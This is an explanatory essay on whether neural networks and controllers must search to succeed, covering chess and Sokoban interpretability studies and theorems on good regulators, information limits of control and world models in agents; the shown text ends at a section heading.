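In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's search a neural network could learn to reproduce. They took about 530 million positions from ten million human games. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken 8,864 days on a single machine. The researchers then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

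The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data. Memorizing positions can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before.

Ruoss and colleagues say that their chess player uses no explicit search. It doesn't look through sequences of moves and replies, but its program uses the network to score every legal move and then plays the one with the highest score, which is itself a short explicit search. They also trained a version that gives a probability for every move in a single pass and plays the most probable. This version is closer to a fixed rule, but in a comparison of small networks trained on equally many examples, it rated about 250 points below the one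 that scores moves one at a time. Scoring moves one at a time may not be the main reason for the gap, since the weaker version was trained only on Stockfish's top move in each position and learned nothing about the others.

Ordinary search also contributed to the match results. In easily won positions, the network rated many moves as near-certain wins and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program therefore checked the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played Stockfish's choice. Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest this rating was lower because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and because people resign lost games that programs play on.

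Their tournament gives a better idea of what search adds. It included versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. Leela has a *policy network*, which suggests moves, and a *value network*, which estimates the chance of winning. The full engine uses both to guide a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many continuations but concentrates on the promising ones.

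| Player | What its program compares | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy network only | Nothing beyond the network's output | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | The position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Many sequences of moves | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | A score for each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
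| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Many sequences of moves | 2711 | 99.8% |

By the usual rating formula, Leela with search would score about 96% against its own policy network. The network that learned from Stockfish is also much weaker than Stockfish itself, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

Later networks have made the one by Ruoss and colleagues less remarkable as a chess player. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network designed for chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this design beat theirs at a similar size, with less computation. One of these networks found a famous king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short had played.

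A stored answer is also much quicker to produce. Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds per position in this setup, and the largest network took 0.06. But the network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the training data. This crude comparison leaves out the time spent training the network.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network may search internally even if the program's code contains no tree search. Training sets millions of parameters, and nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Millidge, like Hobbhahn and Peigné, doubted that networks with a fixed number of layers could do much searching, but a reader replied that nobody knows enough about such networks to be confident of this.

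In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called *activations*, for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the starting player's second.

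They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move. Then they ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations on one square with those from the changed board. If the network uses information about a future move, replacing the activations on the square where that move ends should affect its output more than replacing those on other squares. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations on the third move's destination square had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square would have cut it to about 37%.

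Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. They set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this would have reduced a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. They trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of program trained on a network with random parameters.

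This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. It isn't yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also selected hard puzzles, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. He used 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probability to two first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed close to the limit of how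 far ahead the network looks.

In Cruz's results, one component mattered a great deal when the line ended in checkmate and less when it didn't, while another showed the opposite pattern. This specialization, which Hobbhahn and Peigné had predicted, doesn't suggest one general search procedure. Cruz says he can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

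Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the earlier analyses on puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied the network's output stage to the activations in its middle layers to see which move it would have played if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*, and nearly half of them end in checkmate.

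The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The third move's destination square was again unusually important, and a simple program could read the third move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers favoured safer moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

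To test whether the preference for safety caused these failures, the researchers changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. So the preference explains many of the failures, but it is also useful in some positions. The researchers used a human measure of threats as a stand-in for whatever the network represents, and they tested only one network.

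Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of Leela's tree search rather than to solve puzzles. To test whether this training could explain the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move, so the training objective would have favoured the right answer. The network had probably learned a rule of thumb that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails.

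A very short search would often correct the mistake. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move its policy network chose, so a program that compared just those two positions would nearly always choose correctly. The full engine also solves these puzzles when it has enough time to search.

These results make it harder to say whether the policy network searches. It may represent the winning line, and even compare it with another, but choose its move in some other way. Explicit search requires both scoring the lines and using those scores to choose a move. On this reading, the same network might search in one position and rely on a learned heuristic in another.

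### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

Researchers have given a fuller account of a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it carries information from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for every step. Its code contains no planner and no model of the game's rules.

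*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguished having a plan from searching for one. It defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, while search also requires comparing several plans, which may be partial. The network met the criterion for having a plan. A simple program could predict more than 90% of the boxes' movements 50 steps ahead from the network's activations. Changing the activations redirected the boxes about half the time on average, and 82.5% of the time if success with any reasonable alternative direction counted.

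The network's plans improved when it had more time to compute. The player sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move eliminated about three quarters of this early circling and raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They found no sign that it held several plans at once and no number that represented how good each plan was. Thomas Bush and colleagues reached a different view in a study of the same type of network published in 2025. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, Bush's team changed the network's plans on 200 simple handmade levels and suggested that it searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

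*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the mechanism and overturned part of the 2024 finding. The network keeps many grids, each with one number for every square of the level. In a grid for pushing right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The researchers call these grids *path channels*.

The plan grows by the same rule on every square. If a square has a high number for "right", the rule raises the number for "right" on the next square along. Weaker connections let a path turn a corner. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another can replace it.

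When two paths require pushing a box in different directions, each direction suppresses the other in the network, and the stronger one remains active. The researchers built a level with two equally good paths. Both appeared in the network at first, but within a couple of steps only one remained. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both paths stayed active.

The network depends on these plans. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

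Taufeeque and colleagues base their claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer on this mechanism. The network represents several candidate paths at once and chooses between them by strength. Whether these strengths count as scores is doubtful, because they don't measure path length, even though training penalized every step. The network usually prefers the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target sooner and so gets a head start. This is something like a race between partial paths, with no separate score for each complete path. It fits a broad reading of explicit search, but someone who requires a clear objective function could reasonably disagree.

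The network also shows that a fixed rule and a search can be the same process described at different scales. At each square of the grid, the network only combines nearby numbers in a fixed way, much as a thermostat combines a reading with a setting. Across the whole grid, these calculations produce alternative plans and eliminate all but one.

### Whether hard tasks demand search

No task with a finite number of possible situations strictly requires search while the system is running. A search program with a time limit and no randomness always gives the same answer in the same situation, so a large enough table could reproduce its answers. Nobody could build that table for chess or for a controller that plans many steps ahead. In such cases, a fixed rule can replace search only if the answers follow a pattern that a rule much smaller than the table can capture.

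A fixed rule is enough for a thermostat, and search would add nothing. Chess has far more patterns that a fixed rule can use than its number of positions might suggest, since a network with no tree search in its code can play at grandmaster level. But the same networks play much better when search is added. This is evidence that search helps get the best play from the networks tested so far, although a better network might benefit less from it.

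The chess and Sokoban results give even less support to the stronger claim that networks can do hard tasks with no search anywhere. Stockfish's searches produced the training data for the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, and Leela's own tree search trained its policy network. Leela's policy network looks ahead internally in at least some positions, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network of Ruoss and colleagues may do so too. The Sokoban network had no planner to imitate, but it developed its own planning procedure.

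That last result fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training on varied problems can favour a general search rather than many separate answers, but it shows only that this can happen. Erasing the plans shows how much this kind of network relies on them, but a network of a different design might solve the same levels in another way.

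## What successful control shows about the inside of a controller

To find out how the Sokoban network plans, researchers had to examine and alter its activations. Inferring a system's internal structure from its success alone would be easier. Alex Altair, a researcher at Dovetail, works on the *agent structure problem*, the problem of when this is possible. If something reliably brings about a certain outcome, must it have the parts we associate with an agent, such as a model of its surroundings and a way of using the model to choose actions? If the answer is always yes, the behavioural and structural views of optimization would come together, because anything that steered well enough would search.

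Existing theorems prove much less than this. They show that some kinds of success require information about the environment, or something one could call a model of it. The thermostat is a good test case for these theorems because we know everything inside it.

### Conant and Ashby's theorem

In 1970, W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, and Roger Conant published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome, and a good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible.

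Suppose that in one state the regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so the best regulator never randomizes in this way. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. The regulator then has exactly one response to each state of the system, and they call this mapping from states to responses a model.

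The theorem proves less than its title claims, in two ways. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only the good regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. The mapping may also be too simple to count as a model. For example, if a machine has a button that resets it to zero from any state, a regulator that always presses the button makes the outcome perfectly predictable. But the regulator's response is the same in every state, so nobody could learn anything about the machine from it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model.

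### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more exact result in 1976, the *internal model principle*. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them (as summarized in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini, 2025). The result also requires the cancellation to be robust, meaning it survives small errors in the designer's knowledge of the system.

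The thermostat's integral term, which removes the error that steady weather would otherwise leave, is the simplest example. Steady weather obeys the equation

dw/dt = 0

because a constant stays at whatever value it has. The thermostat's running total z obeys dz/dt = 20 − T, which becomes dz/dt = 0 when the room reaches 20 degrees. So the thermostat contains a part that, in the absence of error, behaves just as steady weather does.

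This running total, z, tracks how much heat the room needs, whatever the reason. With the window closed, one can use it to calculate the outdoor temperature, even though the thermostat has no outdoor thermometer. Since z settles at 10 when it is 0 outside and at 5 when it is 10 outside, the outdoor temperature is 20 − 2z. But if someone opens the window when it is 0 outside, z settles at 20, and the formula incorrectly gives −20.

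Other disturbances require other copies. The integral term can't fully cancel a steady rise in the outdoor temperature, which obeys d²w/dt² = 0. The thermostat can cancel it with a second running total that adds up the first one. In this room, the coefficient of the second total has to stay below 0.2, or the temperature becomes unstable. If the weather swings 5 degrees above and below its average every day, the integral version lets the room swing by about 0.45 degrees. To remove the swing completely, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

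This result does show something about what is inside a controller, but its scope is narrow. It applies only to controllers that cancel a disturbance perfectly, which the proportional thermostat never does. The original theorem also covers only linear systems, and Ruffini notes that versions for nonlinear systems need further conditions. The theorem guarantees a copy of the disturbance's dynamics, which might be as simple as a constant number. A running total doesn't generate or compare possible heater settings.

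### The Watt governor and an observer's beliefs

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor as an example of control without representation. When a steam engine speeds up, the governor's spinning arms rise and close the steam valve. When it slows down, they fall and open the valve. Van Gelder compared this with an imaginary device that measures the speed, calculates the error, works out a correction and then moves the valve. The governor has no such steps. Its arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and he thought that calling the arms' angle a representation of the speed misses how they interact.

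The internal model principle doesn't contradict him. An engine under a heavier load needs more steam. The valve opens wider only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its old speed, as the proportional thermostat stops short of 20 degrees. Since the governor doesn't cancel the disturbance perfectly, the principle doesn't require the governor to contain a model.

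A theorem by Virgo and colleagues does apply to the governor, and to every other good regulator. They describe a device by its possible states, the action it takes in each state, and how its state changes when its sensors receive an input. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of device and environment states that count as success. The device is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a *regulating set*, that the whole system never leaves once inside.

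A crude on/off thermostat shows how this works. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature, switching on at 19 or below and off at 21 or above. At 20 it leaves the switch as it is. Suppose the observer counts any temperature from 19 to 21 as good. The system can then go round these four combinations for ever:

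| Now | One step later |
|---|---|
| On, 19 degrees | On, 20 degrees |
| On, 20 degrees | Off, 21 degrees |
| Off, 21 degrees | Off, 20 degrees |
| Off, 20 degrees | On, 19 degrees |

These four combinations of temperature and switch position form a regulating set. To read beliefs into the thermostat, the observer looks up which temperatures occur with each switch position in the set. When the switch is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, at 20 or 21.

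These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and that the heater is on will expect 20 or 21 next, and will settle on 21 if the thermometer reads 21. The thermostat switches off, and the belief assigned to it becomes 20 or 21, which is less precise but still correct. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose detail like this. They prove that a device regulates its environment, with a given good set and regulating set, exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. Their proof uses the fact that the system never leaves the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always among those that the device's next state allows.

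The result depends on the observer's choices. If 18 and 22 degrees also count as good, the regulating set can include "on, 18" and "off, 22", and "on" then means "18, 19 or 20", even though the thermostat has not changed. Virgo and colleagues accept this and relate it to Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, the beliefs and the goal belong to the observer as much as to the device, but the pattern that makes them fit is a real feature of how the two systems interact.

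For the governor, the theorem assigns a range of possible engine speeds to each angle of the arms. Van Gelder could accept this, because it doesn't imply that the governor calculates anything. The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Under the theorem's interpretation, the doorstop always "believes" that the door is in one of the acceptable states, and it never learns anything more. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in detail as evidence comes in. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial an interpretation is. Without one, we can infer very little about the inside of a controller from the theorem, since even a device with no moving parts satisfies it.

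### How much a bit of information can buy

Another approach is to ask how much a controller's actions depend on the state of what it controls. This requires an exact definition of entropy. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A string of five random bits has 32 equally likely values and an entropy of 5 bits, while a string that everyone knows in advance has an entropy of zero. Let H(X|A) be the entropy that X still has, on average, after one learns the action A. The mutual information between them is then

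I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that this quantity limits what feedback can achieve. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts and Y its state afterwards. A *blind* policy chooses its action without any information about X, as an open-loop controller does. A *sighted* policy can take X into account. Let B be the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. For every policy,

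H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

The derivation, which *Proof Explained* goes through step by step, starts with a single action a. Among the occasions when a sighted policy takes this action, the state X has some distribution. What happens next is exactly what would happen if a blind policy that always takes action a started from that distribution. The entropy therefore falls by at most B:

H(X|A = a) − H(Y|A = a) ≤ B

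This is true of every action, so it is also true on average:

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Learning the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y|A) is no more than H(Y). Replacing it with H(Y) can only make the left side smaller:

H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B

Adding I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem. Each bit of information about the state allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction than a blind policy could achieve.

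### Guessing a five-bit string

*Proof Explained* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A blind player can do no better than always submitting the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32 and each of 30 other strings in one case, so its entropy is

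(2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits

A player who sees the first bit can copy it and guess 1 for the rest, which doubles the chance of a match. Seeing more bits raises that chance further.

| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

To apply the theorem, we need B. Suppose the computer chooses only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability. A blind player who submits 11111 always gets 00000, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. No blind player can reduce the entropy by more than 1 bit from any other starting distribution, so B is 1.

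Suppose we watch a player reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a fall of 2.17. By the theorem, the player's actions share at least 1.17 bits with the computer's string, and they actually share 4. The bound gets closer to the true value if we change the game so that every string ends in 1. The same player then always matches, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, so the theorem guarantees at least 3 shared bits. In the original game, a player who sees only two bits reduces the entropy by 0.36 bits. This is less than B, so the theorem doesn't show that this player's actions share any information with the string.

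The theorem would be false if it compared a player only with blind players who face the same starting distribution. *Proof Explained* shows this with a harsher game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer starts with one of two equally likely strings. A player who knows which string it is uses 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy from 1 bit to zero. The best blind player is right half the time and raises the entropy to about 3.5 bits, so 1 bit of information has made a difference of 3.5 bits. The correct value of B in this game is zero, which a blind player achieves when there is only one possible string.

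Having information also doesn't guarantee success; the theorem shows only that success requires it. A player who sees all five bits and always submits the opposite of each one shares 5 bits of information with the computer's string but never matches it.

### The bound for a thermostat

For example, an on/off thermostat might control a perfectly insulated room that is equally likely to start at any whole temperature from 16 to 23 degrees. With eight possibilities, the temperature has 3 bits of entropy. Turning the heater on raises the temperature by 4 degrees, and leaving it off changes nothing. The thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees. A room that starts at 16 to 19 degrees ends up at 20 to 23, and a warmer room stays at the same temperature. This leaves four equally likely temperatures, so the entropy falls to 2 bits.

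A blind policy can't reduce the entropy here, because always heating moves all eight temperatures up by 4 degrees. So B is zero, and the theorem implies that the thermostat's actions share at least 1 bit with the temperature. They share exactly 1 bit, the most a choice between on and off can carry. No on/off controller could narrow the range faster in this room, even with a better thermometer or more computation.

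The conclusion does not follow if the room leaks heat and each step lasts several days. With the heater off, the room then ends at the outdoor temperature, whatever temperature it started at. A blind policy can therefore remove all 3 bits, so the theorem no longer shows that the thermostat measures anything, even though the thermostat still measures the temperature. The unheated room's attractor caused the same problem for definitions based on convergence.

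*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) applies the theorem to proportional control. The controller measures how far a variable, such as temperature, is from its target and subtracts the measured error. If the thermometer resolves only whole degrees and the error is spread evenly over 8 degrees, the controller gathers 3 bits and shrinks the spread to 1 degree, reducing the entropy by 3 bits. With a noisy thermometer, correcting the whole measured error wastes information because the controller also responds to the noise. For example, if the errors have three times the variance of the noise, the measurement carries 1 bit, but the full correction removes only 0.79 bits of entropy. Correcting three quarters of the measured error removes the full bit, so in this case a fixed rule with the right gain reduces entropy as much as any controller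 could with the same information.

### When low entropy is not the goal

By the theorem's measure, a room that always ends up freezing is as well controlled as one that always ends up at 20 degrees, because both have low entropy. An extension from August 2026 replaces entropy with distance from a *goal distribution*, the probabilities one would like the outcomes to have. The loss is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of mismatch, between the goal distribution and the actual one. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in a given situation is log₂(1/s), where s is the chance of success.

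Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone going out must take an umbrella if it is raining and leave it behind if it isn't. A person who knows nothing about the weather can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a one-half chance of success in either weather and a loss of 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella gives an infinite loss, because it never succeeds on dry days. A person who checks the weather succeeds every time and has no loss.

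The extended theorem guarantees that a policy's actions share at least this much information with the environment:

(best blind loss) − (actual loss) − (a correction)

The correction is zero when the policy meets its goal exactly. The person who is always suitably equipped must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, and they have exactly 1 bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't help in this case, because success and failure can reduce uncertainty equally. A person who checks the weather turns 1 bit of uncertainty about rain into certain success, but someone who always stays at home turns the same 1 bit into certain failure without checking. The extension also covers goals that require variety. A good poker player has to bluff with some hands and fold others in the right proportions, because opponents can exploit anyone who always reacts the same way.

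### Information rates in continuing control

Both theorems describe a single action, but a thermostat acts repeatedly as the weather disturbs the room. Adding up the single-step bounds would count the same information many times, since successive readings overlap. Touchette and Lloyd therefore suggested a continuous-time version that counts only the new information the controller gains. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, derive a simpler bound for a system held in a steady range of states. Information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to grow if the controller were switched off.

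One of their examples is a particle that random collisions push around while a spring-like force pulls it back. A room obeys the same equation if gusts and open doors disturb its temperature at random while leakage pulls it back towards an average. Let s be the variance of the controlled temperature divided by its variance without control. For the room with a leak of 0.1, the minimum information rate is

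0.1 × (1/s − 1)

in natural units per hour, each of which is about 1.44 bits. To make the fluctuations half as large, s has to be 1/4, and the controller needs at least 0.43 bits per hour. To make them a tenth as large, it needs about 14 bits per hour. If the uncontrolled fluctuations are already acceptable, it needs none.

Leighton and colleagues also work out which rule achieves a given variance with the least information. For the particle, this rule is proportional feedback with added random noise, and their formulas show that it reaches the bound exactly. For the room with its fluctuations halved, the best gain is 0.6. The noise makes each action reveal less about the temperature, so the controller uses less information. Even the controller that uses the least information for this task is therefore a feedback rule that doesn't compare candidates.

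Bacteria provide a similar case. Consider a model swimmer that has very little information and can sense only how well its heading matches the direction of increasing concentration. Its best strategy is to reverse direction at a rate that depends on its current heading, without using memory. Some bacteria, including *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, swim this way. *E. coli*, which runs and tumbles, does markedly worse than an unrestricted swimmer using the best strategy.

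### A version without probabilities

Ruffini tries to do without probabilities for the signals by measuring complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given record. A good regulator makes the record of what happens simpler than it would be with the regulator off, and Δ is the difference in bits. The regulator contains a model, in his sense, if knowing its program makes it possible to describe the world's program more briefly. M is the number of bits saved. If shorter programs are more likely in advance, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times

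2^(M − Δ)

So each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves the limit on that pair's probability.

Ruffini concludes that a large Δ makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little with the world. This doesn't follow from the bound alone, because the bound applies to one pair of world and regulator at a time, and there may be exponentially many pairs. For example, a world might produce a complicated signal until it receives any input, then go quiet. A regulator that always sends the same signal creates a large Δ, though it contains no information about that world. Each such world is improbable, but there are a great many, one for each complicated signal. This is the same problem as the reset button, and Touchette and Lloyd avoid it by subtracting what a blind policy could do.

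### World models in general agents

The results so far concern a controller with one task, while Richens and colleagues ask what a system must know if it can pursue many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. A *world model* is an approximation of these transition probabilities.

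The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of any such agent, one can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

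√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the error is 0.75 at depth 2, which is too loose to be useful. The bound falls to 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001.

The proof uses an agent's choices to infer how its environment behaves. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate. The agent can commit either to opening the gate more than k times in 100 pulls or to opening it at most k times. If the lever works 70% of the time, a competent agent switches from the first commitment to the second when k is around 70. An observer can therefore estimate the lever's reliability from where the agent switches, without pulling the lever.

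Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, so it didn't meet the theorem's condition. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agent became able to handle deeper goals.

They also prove that the requirement does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The thermostat falls outside the main theorem for a related reason. Its dial can set many goals, but each is a single temperature, and none requires comparing courses of action.

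The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where these assumptions fail. Even with these extensions, the result shows only that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not prove the agent uses it to plan.

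### What one optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, drop the demand for many goals. Their agent has a single reward function, which assigns a value to each state and isn't the same everywhere, and its policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The environment has n states and m actions. Before learning the policy, an observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

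n log₂ m

bits of information about the environment.

A policy chooses one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. With three states and two actions, there are eight. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in the same share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions produces an equally likely environment with a different optimal policy. Learning which policy is optimal therefore rules out seven eighths of the environments, which amounts to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the environment.

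In an environment the size of the one that Richens and colleagues tested, the optimal policy for one reward gives about 46 bits of information about the environment. A full description consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, each of which could take unlimited digits to write down. Success at one goal therefore requires far less knowledge than success at all the goals in the theorem about general agents.

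The exact figure depends on what the observer believed beforehand. For a thermostat in a room with six possible temperatures and two actions, heating and not heating, the formula gives 6 bits. This calculation assumes the heater is as likely to cool the room as to warm it. The proof also works for other starting beliefs that treat the actions alike. Anyone who knows what a heater does doesn't treat them alike, and so learns less from seeing the thermostat heat a cold room.

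This information also differs from what Touchette and Lloyd measure. Their bound concerns the environment's current state, such as the temperature, which the thermostat has to measure again each time it acts. Harwood and colleagues measure information about the environment's rules, such as the fact that heating makes a room warmer. Someone built that information into the thermostat by wiring it the right way round, so the thermostat never has to learn it. This kind of information may therefore show how a controller was built rather than what it computes when it runs.

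### From information to search

The table compares what each theorem demands with what it delivers.

| Result | What the system has to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Make an outcome as predictable as possible, without needless randomness | One response to each state, possibly always the same one |
| Francis and Wonham | Cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly in a linear system | A copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances |
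| Virgo and colleagues | Stay within a good set | Beliefs that an observer can assign consistently |
| Touchette and Lloyd | Reduce entropy more than any blind policy can | Mutual information between action and state |
| Leighton and colleagues | Hold a fluctuating system in a steady range | A minimum flow of information to the control actions |
| Richens and colleagues | Do nearly as well as possible at many multi-step goals | A policy that encodes the transition probabilities |
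| Harwood and colleagues | Maximize one reward, in an environment about which the observer knew nothing | n log₂ m bits about the environment's rules |

Search does not appear in the last column. For each of the first five results, some version of the thermostat or another fixed rule meets the requirement without scoring any candidates. The results on general agents and optimal policies cover much more capable systems, but they depend only on the policy, so they apply equally to an agent that plans and to a lookup table of its answers. The table for a general agent encodes a world model in the sense that one could work out the transition probabilities from its entries. But a device that follows the table reads one entry at a time and never uses the model to predict anything.

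These theorems therefore answer at most part of Altair's question. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an internal model, and they describe the need for a world model as one component of the agent structure problem. A theorem showing that a controller must search would have to exclude the lookup table, most likely by limiting the device's size or running time. It would also have to rule out every compact rule that exploits patterns in the task, such as the one-line rule that works for the thermostat.

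## What the answer means for goal-directedness and agency

People usually call something an agent if it can steer outcomes towards a goal, and call it goal-directed to the extent that a goal explains what it does. The theorems on world models don't show that such a system has to search, so whether a thermostat is an agent still depends on the definition. If all steering towards a target counts, agents are very common. A narrower definition needs another condition, and search is only one of those that people have proposed.

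### From a bottle cap to a chess program

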